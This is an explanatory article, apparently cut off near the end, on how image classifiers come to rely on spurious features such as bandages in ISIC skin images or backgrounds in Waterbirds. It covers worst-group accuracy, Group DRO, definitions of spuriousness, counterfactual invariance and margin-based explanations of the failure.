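# Spurious subgroup features in image classifiers and training for consistency under counterfactual edits

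## Average accuracy and the subgroups it hides

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as benign or malignant, waterbird or landbird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on labelled examples. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of unseen test images it classifies correctly. Average accuracy can be high even when the network fails on a whole kind of image because it relies on a feature that accompanies the class in the training images but doesn't define it. One family of remedies edits images to change only that feature and trains the network to produce the same output before and after the edit.

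Skin cancer diagnosis is a well-studied example. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of skin lesion photographs, and many of its benign images show a large coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, described the patches as band-aids and found them on about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, described them as colour calibration charts and counted 8,973 of them among 19,298 benign images, or 46 percent. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the pattern comes from a study of moles in children, whose investigators placed the patches next to healthy lesions.

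A network can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is benign and still score well on ISIC. Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network and found that it recognised 99.9 percent of the benign lesions with a bandage, but only 53.7 percent of those without one. They then cut bandages out of benign photographs and pasted them beside the malignant lesions in 361 test images. The share of these cancers that the network detected fell from 88.6 percent to 19.1 percent, although the lesions were unchanged.

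The pasting experiment is better evidence than the gap between the two kinds of benign image, because the bandaged images seem to be easier to classify even without the bandages. When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the bandages, the network still got 78.8 percent of the images right. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) offers a possible reason: the photographs with bandages are consistently at a smaller scale.

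### Training by average loss

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a single image. This number is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

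$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\theta; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, $y_i$ its class, $\theta$ the parameters, $\ell$ the loss and $n$ the number of images. In practice, training starts from initial parameters and adjusts them slightly with each small batch of images, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Every image has the same weight, $1/n$, so a kind of image that makes up one percent of the training set supplies one percent of the terms in the sum. The formula has no extra penalty for doing poorly on that kind of image.

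### Subgroups and worst-group accuracy

An attribute, written $z$, is a property of the image other than its class, such as the presence of a bandage, the background, or the sex of the person shown. A subgroup (many papers say "group") consists of all images of one class that share one value of the attribute, so two classes and two attribute values make four subgroups. Majority subgroups have the usual pairing of class and attribute, such as waterbirds on water, while minority subgroups have an unusual pairing, such as waterbirds on land.

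Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the classifier handles worst:

$$\min_{(y,z)} \; \Pr\big(\hat{y} = y \mid y, z\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. Some papers call it robust accuracy. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that it covers even the extreme case in which all the test images come from one subgroup. Average accuracy on any mixture of the subgroups lies somewhere between the best and the worst of them, so worst-group accuracy is a floor that holds however the proportions shift. It is no floor for images of a new kind.

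### Three datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs, using the pixel-level outlines supplied with the collection, and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or natural lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird".

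In the Waterbirds training set, 95 percent of each class appears on its usual background and 5 percent on the other. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the minority subgroups have enough images for a stable measurement. Jo and colleagues note that some images in the dataset are mislabeled, so a perfect score is not a sensible target.

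CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, usually used to classify hair as blond or non-blond, with sex as the attribute. Its 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Women make up 94 percent of the blond class but only about half of the non-blond class. In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) wanted hair and sex to be linked in both classes, so they kept only 4,054 of the non-blond women, chosen at random. Their results on this reduced version, CelebA-Undersampled, are not comparable with results on the full set.

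For ISIC, the same team trained on 8,062 benign images without a bandage, 7,420 benign images with one, and 1,843 malignant images without one. The fourth subgroup, malignant images with a bandage, is empty. The archive therefore can't be used to measure a classifier's accuracy on such images, so Nauta and colleagues had to make them. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also uses the bandages to test a method for repairing networks after training.

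### Standard training, subgroup by subgroup

The table shows the accuracy Goel and colleagues published for ERM on each Waterbirds subgroup, alongside the ERM baseline from *SAGE*. For that baseline, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) report only the worst-subgroup and average accuracy.

| Waterbirds | Training images | ERM accuracy (%), Goel and colleagues | ERM accuracy (%), Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
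| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 98.9 | – |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 75.1 | – |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.7 | – |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95.0 | – |
| Worst subgroup | | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Average | | 86.3 | 90.8 |

Accuracy on landbirds falls 24 points when the background changes from land to water, and accuracy on waterbirds falls 22 points when it changes from water to land. The background changes are opposite, so birds being harder to see against one of the backgrounds cannot by itself explain both drops.

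Papers compute average accuracy in different ways. The 86.3 percent comes from a test set in which half of each class stands on the unusual background. Weighting the same four accuracies by the subgroups' shares of the training set raises the average to 96.8 percent. A developer who set aside a random part of the training data for testing would see roughly this figure, which doesn't reveal the low accuracy on some subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues use this weighting, and for ERM they found an average of 97.3 percent with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95 percent, and wrong on every image in both minority subgroups.

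Average accuracy is also an unreliable way to rank networks. When Sagawa and colleagues ran ERM with a strong penalty on large parameters, average accuracy fell only to 95.7 percent, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3 percent. When they instead stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8 percent and worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent. The averages of the three networks differ by less than four points, while their worst-group accuracies range from 6.7 to 60.0 percent. The network that scored 60.0 percent on its worst subgroup at test time had classified every training image correctly, including those in minority subgroups, so the problem was not visible in its training accuracy either.

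The pattern is the same or worse on the full CelebA set. Sagawa and colleagues found an average accuracy of 94.8 percent but only 41.1 percent on the worst subgroup. The 2026 baselines are close, at 94.9 and 47.7 percent in Jo and colleagues and 95.5 and 44.6 percent in Luo and colleagues.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy persists in newer networks with far more pretraining. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two networks pretrained to match images with text. After ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds, CLIP reached 88.8 percent accuracy on average and 72.6 percent on its worst subgroup, and SigLIP 2 reached 86.9 and 70.3 percent. When the researchers removed the minority subgroups entirely from the training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 23.8 percent for CLIP and 19.4 percent for SigLIP 2.

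Small differences between papers are unreliable, though. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0 percent in Sagawa and colleagues, 62.6 in Jo and colleagues, and 70.8 in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026). The result depends on choices such as when to stop training and how to prepare the images. Sagawa and colleagues cropped each picture to its centre, which removes some of the background, while Goel and colleagues kept the whole frame. Results also vary by chance, and the baseline of Luo and colleagues had a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. A twenty-point lead over ERM reflects a real improvement, but a lead of one or two points over a figure from another paper may not.

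### Group DRO

If the average is the wrong target, an obvious alternative is to train on the worst subgroup directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it for large neural networks, replaces the average over all images with a maximum over subgroups:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(\theta; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

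where $g$ runs over the subgroups and $n_g$ is the number of training images in subgroup $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land now count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, provided that their average loss is the highest.

Switching abruptly from one worst subgroup to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each subgroup and gradually gives more weight to subgroups with high loss. At every step it multiplies the current subgroup's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the current loss on that subgroup and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the model's parameters in proportion to the current subgroup's weight.

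Group DRO's formula is not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is near zero in all subgroups, minimizing the maximum loss is little different from minimizing the average. With ordinary settings, Group DRO reached 41.1 percent worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly. A strong penalty on large parameters raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6 percent on Waterbirds and 86.7 percent on CelebA. They then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each subgroup's loss, with $C$ a constant to tune, because small subgroups suffer more from overfitting. This raised the figures to 90.5 and 87.8 percent. Their best-tuned version reached 91.4 percent on Waterbirds, but its average accuracy was 93.5 percent, compared with 97.0 for ERM. In later papers, the Group DRO baseline on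 Waterbirds is mostly near 90 percent, though Goel and colleagues got only 83.8.

The method requires someone to decide in advance which attribute matters and record its value for every training image, though the classifier does not need it at test time. The method can still work when these labels are somewhat wrong. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with "wearing lipstick", added four irrelevant attributes, and obtained 78.9 percent accuracy on the worst of the original four subgroups, compared with 37.8 percent for ERM with the same strong penalty.

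On ISIC, a harder case, Goel and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 65.0 percent for Group DRO and 65.6 percent for ERM, counting only the three subgroups that exist in the dataset. Group DRO cannot compute a loss for the fourth subgroup, malignant lesions beside a bandage, because the training set contains no such images.

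## What makes a feature spurious

The bandages in ISIC are an easy case, because they are unlikely to be useful evidence about a mole in any clinic. Other features are harder to judge, and researchers use "spurious" in several senses. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable influences both of the correlated ones. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that used a causal definition. They found 126 that judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data, 104 by whether it is relevant to the task, 80 by whether it is harmful, and 53 by whether a human would use it. Some papers are counted more than once.

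### Three definitions

Under the stability definition, a feature is spurious if its correlation with the label changes between training and use. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact version, in which a feature is stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment, such as every hospital or camera, and unstable otherwise. Anyone with labelled data from several environments can check whether a feature is stable.

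It is hard to decide which environments the definition should cover. As Bell and Wang point out, every correlation fails in some conceivable set of images, so a definition that covers all of them would make every feature spurious. A definition that covers only held-out ISIC images would not count the bandage as spurious. The stability definition can also classify a real cause as spurious. Suppose a lung disease depends on smoking, which is recorded in the data, and on asbestos exposure, which is not. The disease rate among smokers will then differ between a shipyard town and a farming town, although smoking causes the disease in both. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show that this can happen whenever some causes of the label are unobserved.

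The causal definition is closer to the one in statistics. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses it when describing misleading features as lacking a causal link to the target. Bell and Wang offer a counterexample from astronomy. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but moonlight still predicts the tide reasonably well.

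The causal definition is also hard to apply to photographs. Webbed feet in a picture don't make the bird a waterbird, so every part of the image would be spurious if the definition were read literally. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, instead use a counterfactual definition, under which a feature is not spurious if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define spuriousness in text similarly, but concede that their definition may be too strict because context can alter the effect of almost any feature.

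*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a correlation as spurious if the model depends on something that the analyst thinks shouldn't matter. This definition works for the moonlight, but it fails when the analyst is wrong. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of age in brain scans. Researchers often treat age as a sensitive attribute, but it is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a classifier trained to ignore it would predict patients' outcomes less well.

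The analyst's judgement of what is irrelevant can also depend on which classes the dataset happens to include. Bell and Wang describe a photograph of an angler posing with a catch. It comes from ImageNet, a large image collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and is labelled "tench", a kind of fish. The angler counts as irrelevant because ImageNet has a class for tench and none for anglers. Still, the stability and causal definitions also need an analyst, since someone has to list the environments or draw the causal graph.

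### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turn the analyst's judgement into a condition on the classifier. Let $Z$ be the attribute that should not influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the image that would have been seen had the attribute been $z$, with all else left as it was. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

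except perhaps on a set of images with probability zero. In Waterbirds, $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ could be the same gull on a lake and in a bamboo forest. Only one of the two pictures exists in the dataset, and a counterfactual edit is an attempt to make the other.

The condition applies to each image separately, which makes it stricter than any comparison of averages. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example that carries over to classifiers. Suppose one fair coin toss determines the attribute, a second determines some other detail of the image, and the classifier outputs 1 when the two results differ. The output is 1 half of the time for either value of the attribute, so the output and the attribute are statistically independent. Yet changing only the attribute always flips the output. Fawkes and Evans also prove that no set of independences bounds how often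 a two-class classifier gives the same output for $X(z)$ and $X(z')$. Veitch and colleagues derive training penalties from such independences and acknowledge that satisfying them does not guarantee invariance. Comparing outputs on accurate edited pairs avoids this problem because it tests the invariance directly.

Invariance is no guarantee of accuracy. A classifier that calls every bird a landbird satisfies the condition perfectly.

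### Where the correlation comes from

Veitch and colleagues consider two ways a label and an attribute can become correlated without either causing the other. The first is confounding, in which a common cause influences both. In a well-known chest X-ray study, technicians placed a metal token in the corner of the image, and its position varied by hospital. Pneumonia rates also varied by hospital, so the hospital was a common cause of the token's position and the disease rate. The second is selection, in which an image's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the label and the attribute. Goel and colleagues used selection deliberately when they discarded most of CelebA's non-blond women.

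The direction of causation between image and label also matters. A melanoma changes how the skin looks, so when the label is a biopsy result, the label causes the image. This is called the anti-causal case because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. If the label is instead viewers' beauty rating of a photograph, the image causes the label. The same scan can belong to either case, depending on whether the label came from a laboratory test or from a radiologist who looked at the scan.

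Veitch and colleagues then divide the image into three parts. In the anti-causal case, one part depends on the label but not on the attribute, such as a bird's beak and plumage. Another depends on the attribute but not on the label, such as the trees behind the bird. The third depends on both. In a natural photograph, this might be the visible feet, since a duck's feet show on land but not in water. Waterbirds images have almost no such part because the birds were cut out and pasted onto the backgrounds.

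The association between label and attribute is "purely spurious" if the attribute and the part of the image it doesn't affect together contain all the image's information about the label. This condition nearly holds for Waterbirds. It fails for natural photographs if visible feet help identify a bird whose beak and plumage leave some doubt.

### After the correlation shifts

Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues concerns a classifier that learns from one distribution of images, $P$, and then meets another, $Q$. The confounder or the selection rule may differ between them, but the causal graph and the share of each class must be the same. Veitch and colleagues call such distributions causally compatible. The theorem holds for squared error and for the negative-logarithm loss, and it needs any one of these conditions:

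- The label causes the image.
- The image causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection without confounding.
- The image causes the label, the association is purely spurious, it comes from confounding without selection, and the effects of image and confounder on the label simply add up.

The invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on $P$ then also has the lowest expected loss on $Q$ of any invariant classifier. A developer could therefore find it without images from the new setting.

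The proof is short when the label causes the image. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the image that the attribute doesn't affect, here the bird, $b$. The best it can do is output the probability of each class given the bird, which by Bayes' rule is

$$P(y \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(b \mid y')\,P(y')}$$

Putting more waterbirds on land doesn't change what waterbirds look like, so $P(b \mid y)$ is the same before and after the shift. The class shares $P(y)$ are also the same, by assumption. The right-hand side is therefore unchanged, and so is the best invariant classifier.

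Both steps can fail in practice. When a skin classifier is moved from a family doctor's office to a cancer clinic, a much larger share of the lesions it classifies will be malignant. In natural photographs, the waterbirds on land may be mostly gulls and those at sea mostly albatrosses, so changing the background also changes what the average waterbird looks like. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of dependence as the main limitation of their framework. When it is present, their training method discards more information than it needs to.

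Theorem 4.2 compares invariant classifiers only with one another, so it does not show whether a classifier that uses the attribute could do better. Theorem 4.4 addresses this by using the minimax classifier as the standard of comparison. This is the classifier with the lowest loss on whichever causally compatible distribution is worst for it. The best invariant classifier is not always minimax. Suppose that the label and attribute are each 0 or 1, and that the image shows a mark only when both are 1. Changing the attribute can remove the mark, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it and can only make a constant guess. But an image with the mark always has label 1, however the correlation between label and attribute shifts, so a classifier that uses the mark does better under every such shift.

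The two classifiers are the same if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and there is overlap, meaning that every attribute value found with one class also occurs with another. ISIC lacks overlap because none of its malignant lesions has a bandage. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that ignoring bandages is the best worst-case policy there, though there are good medical reasons to think it is. Even with overlap, the guarantee covers only the worst case, and a classifier that uses the background may well have lower loss if the correlation holds or weakens only a little.

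### Habitat, sex and hair colour

A wild duck is usually on water because it is a duck, so habitat is real evidence about species. A birdwatching app could reasonably use it, especially for a distant silhouette, but the same rule would cause errors at a rescue centre where ducks sit on straw. The stability definition correctly classes habitat as spurious at the rescue centre but not in the app. The causal definition is less helpful, because species does influence habitat. The graphs of Veitch and colleagues contain no arrow from label to attribute, so their theorems don't cover natural habitat. The theorems do apply to Waterbirds, because its makers chose the backgrounds.

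Sex in chest X-rays is a more difficult case. A network can predict it from the image almost without error. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to predict patients' sex and measured the probability that they would correctly rank a random pair of one male and one female patient, where guessing gives 0.5. The probability was 0.98 and 0.99 on two large chest X-ray collections, compared with 0.64 on retinal photographs.

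*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes three reasons a disease classifier might come to use information about a patient's sex. The disease may be more common in one sex in the data. Doctors may diagnose one sex later, so that the disease looks more advanced in those patients. Or the people who assign the labels may apply different standards to men and women.

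Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist in an unbiased clinic. It would if it came from a difference in anatomy, but not if it came from a habit of underdiagnosing women. Their example of an anatomical difference is breast density, which makes breast cancer look different in men and women. No one can tell from the images and labels alone which kind of link is present, because opposite causal explanations can fit the same data equally well.

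Jones and Glocker measured the harm from biased labels by relabelling a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, training a network on the result and testing it on correct labels. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the network could hardly tell the groups apart. When it could tell them apart, as with sex in chest X-rays, accuracy fell most for the mislabelled group, which is consistent with the network having learned a separate rule for that group.

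Requiring a chest X-ray classifier to be fully invariant to sex may be too strict. Fawkes and Evans prove that if every input depends on the attribute, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables the only invariant functions are constants. Sex affects body size, breast tissue and many other features of the image, so a classifier that ignored everything sex influences might have little information left. Requiring consistency under an edit that changes only some of these features is a weaker condition, which a useful classifier can meet.

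The definitions also disagree about hair colour in CelebA. Blond celebrities will probably continue to be mostly women, so the correlation between sex and blond hair is fairly stable. It may even be partly causal, if women bleach their hair more often than men do. Sex is still a poor feature because the task is to report the colour of hair that is visible in the photograph. This is the analyst's argument, and it seems right here. Bell and Wang add that researchers call this correlation spurious because sex is a sensitive attribute, although the correlation is unlikely to do much representational harm.

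### The case for keeping spurious features

A classifier that ignores a predictive feature loses information about the label. Jones and Glocker prove a version of this for networks whose internal representation of the image must carry no information about the attribute. If the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, such a network can't discard attribute information that ERM would have used without also losing information relevant to the label. Removing the feature makes sense only if the developer expects its correlation with the label to change.

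*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can hurt accuracy even when the core features fully determine the label. Let the label be $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature be $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, which adds no information beyond $z_1$ and $z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training picks the smallest weights that fit this example. Without $s$, the model learns $\hat{y} = 2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$. With $s$, it learns $\hat{y} = z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2, so using $s$ helps when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and hurts when it is outside that range.

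They also trained small networks to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs, with earrings as the spurious feature:

| CelebA images | Share of images (%) | Accuracy with earrings input (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

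Removing the earrings input lowered average accuracy by one point and raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by 26 points. Many developers would accept that trade, although accuracy fell by 11 points for people wearing both lipstick and earrings. The experiment is only indirect evidence about edited images, because Khani and Liang removed a separate yes-or-no input for earrings and left the photographs unchanged. They also used only 1,000 labelled examples, and in a similar test with handwritten digits the accuracy gap narrowed as the training set grew. The network without the earrings input recovered some of the lost accuracy, reaching an average of 83.2 percent, when it also learned from the predictions of the network that had it on 50,000 unlabelled photographs.

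Eastwood and colleagues go further and put the unstable feature back to work in each new environment. They tested this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which shape gives the right label 75 percent of the time and colour is more informative, but with a link to the label that varies between environments. Their method first trains a classifier on shape alone and uses it to guess labels for unlabelled images from the new environment. A second classifier learns from these guesses how colour relates to the label there. Because the guesses contain errors, the method corrects for them:

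$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid \text{colour}] = \frac{\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{colour}] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the guess and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the shares of correct guesses in the two classes. If both are 0.75 and 70 percent of red digits receive the guess 1, the true share is $(0.70 + 0.75 - 1)/0.5$, or 90 percent.

In an environment where the link between colour and label had changed sharply, ERM scored 27.9 percent, the shape classifier 70.6 percent and the combined method 88.1 percent. The proof requires shape and colour to be independent within each class, and the method needs a batch of images from the new environment to adapt. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, the combined method did no better than properly tuned alternatives.

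A small simulation by Zuo and Wang shows that a proxy's usefulness depends on the expected shift. The outcome is the sum of a visible cause, a hidden cause and noise, and another variable is a proxy for the hidden cause. From their equations, the expected squared error is 2 for the best predictor that uses only the visible cause and 1.5 for the best one that also uses the proxy. If the hidden cause shifts, the proxy becomes more useful because it partly tracks the change. If the proxy becomes noisier, a predictor that uses it and was fitted before the change loses its advantage once the added noise has a variance above 2.

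Zuo and Wang therefore choose which variables to use in each new environment by looking at its unlabelled data. Their gains were small in one of two applications, a census income task. They also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to make this choice, because a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in the proxy can change the data in the same way but require opposite choices. In those cases, the developer has to know something about where the predictor will be used.

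## Why a low average error can rest on a spurious feature

Standard training can produce a classifier that relies on a feature even when people know the feature is spurious. In some datasets, the classifier with the lowest average error uses the feature. In others, a classifier that ignored it could have an equally low average error, but training still tends to produce one that relies on it.

### When the attribute is the better predictor

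Suppose that two classes are equally common, that a core feature indicates the right class in 80 percent of images, and that an attribute agrees with the label in 95 percent. Suppose also that the two are independent given the label, so that the core feature is just as reliable on an unusual background as on a usual one. They then point to different classes in 23 percent of images, and in those conflicts the odds favour the attribute:

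$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.19}{0.04} = \frac{19}{4}$$

The predictor with the lowest average error therefore follows the attribute every time. Its accuracy is 95 percent overall and 0 percent on the minority subgroups. The core feature affects only the predictor's confidence, which is 99 percent when the core feature agrees with the attribute and 83 percent when they conflict.

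A predictor that uses only the core feature is 80 percent accurate in every subgroup, and no predictor limited to the core feature and the attribute can do better on its worst subgroup. Once deployed, a predictor that follows the attribute has an accuracy equal to the share of images in which attribute and label agree, so the core-only predictor is more accurate when that share falls below 80 percent. A developer who expects the share to fall only from 95 to 90 percent would lose accuracy by ignoring the attribute.

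A classifier trained on more data of the same kind would still rely on the attribute, because following it is already the best policy for that distribution. Weighting every subgroup equally would remove this advantage, since the attribute would then agree with the label only half the time.

The argument requires the core feature to be less reliable than the attribute. That is plausible for skin lesions, which doctors can't always diagnose from a photograph. It is much less plausible for Waterbirds or CelebA, where the bird or the hair is usually in plain view. If the core feature were right 96 percent of the time, the best average predictor would follow it whenever the two disagreed. ERM still does badly on the minority subgroups of both datasets, so there must be another explanation.

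### Maximum-margin classifiers

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why reliance persists when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They studied linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot x$, and predict class $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The margin on an example is $y\,(w \cdot x)$. It is positive when the prediction is right. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

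$$\min_{w} \; \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i$$

Standard training leads toward this classifier. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the negative-logarithm loss further, and gradient descent slowly turns the weights toward the maximum-margin direction. *Position* (2026) credits Soudry and colleagues with the proof for linear models, and Lyu and Li with an extension to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

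A small example shows how a classifier can come to use a spurious attribute. Suppose each training image consists of two numbers, a core value equal to $y$ and an attribute value equal to $2y$, so the image is either $(1, 2)$ or $(-1, -2)$. Either number identifies the class perfectly, but the attribute is twice as large. The only constraint is $w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are $w = (0.2, 0.4)$. A minority image of class $+1$ has a core value of 1 and an attribute value of $-2$, so its margin is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ and the classifier gets it wrong.

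Adding one such image to the training set adds the constraint $w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$. Together the two constraints imply $w_1 \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are now $w = (1, 0)$, which ignore the attribute. Adding more copies of the majority image does not change this result, because each copy only repeats the same constraint.

In Zaazou and Thomas's results without minority training images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to about 20 percent, which is consistent with this explanation. But the 240 minority images in the full training set don't correct the classifier, although the example suggests they should be more than enough.

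### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the discrepancy to how hard real images are to separate. They sorted handwritten digits into two classes, turned each digit into a long list of random features, and added one number to represent background colour. The random features were enough to classify every training digit, but with more digits, the weights had to be larger to give every digit a margin of 1. They treat this growth as an observed fact and suspect it occurs because larger samples contain rarer, harder digits.

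The minority subgroups contain few examples, so fairly small weights on the core features can separate them. Separating the whole training set on core features takes much larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap geometric skew. Because of it, a classifier can keep its weights small by using the spurious attribute for the majority and modest weights on the core features for the minority.

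One hard image is enough to produce the effect in the two-number example. If we add a majority image $(0.25, 2)$, perhaps a bird half hidden by reeds, and keep the minority image $(1, -2)$, a classifier that used only the core value would need a weight of 4. The maximum-margin weights are instead $(1.6, 0.3)$. With these weights, a half-hidden bird on the unusual background has a margin of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the classifier gets it wrong even though the bird's core value has the right sign.

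For an attribute with values of $+1$ and $-1$, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight $w_{\text{attr}}$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{attr}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

where $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\text{all}}$ are the smallest core-only weights that separate the minority images and all the images. If $r$ is 0.01, the attribute's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the attribute then lowers a majority image's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any image whose margin was 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The lower bound guarantees nothing once $r$ reaches 0.25.

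Geometric skew affects the classifier that training would reach if it ran forever, while statistical skew arises because training stops. Suppose 95 percent of the images in the two-number example are majority images, and the half-hidden bird is left out. At the start, every image has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights along the average of $y\,x$. This average is 1 for the core value and $2 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.8$ for the attribute, so the first step increases the attribute's weight more. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for which feature an idealised network learns faster at first.

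Later training steps correct the imbalance, but they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without geometric skew, the ratio of the attribute's contribution to the core feature's contribution falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving this ratio therefore requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. Their upper bound on the ratio also grows with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the majority's share of the data. This factor is 2.9 when the majority makes up 95 percent of the data and 0.4 when it makes up 60 percent.

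One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by using two copies of every image, one with the attribute matching the label and one with it reversed. The matching copies were then repeated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating images adds no new constraints, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the ten-to-one set were still more sensitive to changes in the attribute than networks trained on the balanced set. This held for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

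### Memorising the exceptions

Large enough models can also fit minority images by memorising them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by varying model size. A model is overparameterised when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. ERM did badly on the worst subgroup at every size, so they used reweighting, which divides each image's loss by its subgroup's share of the training set. For CelebA, they trained a ResNet10 network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the output of a fixed, pretrained network through up to 10,000 random features and trained only a linear classifier on top.

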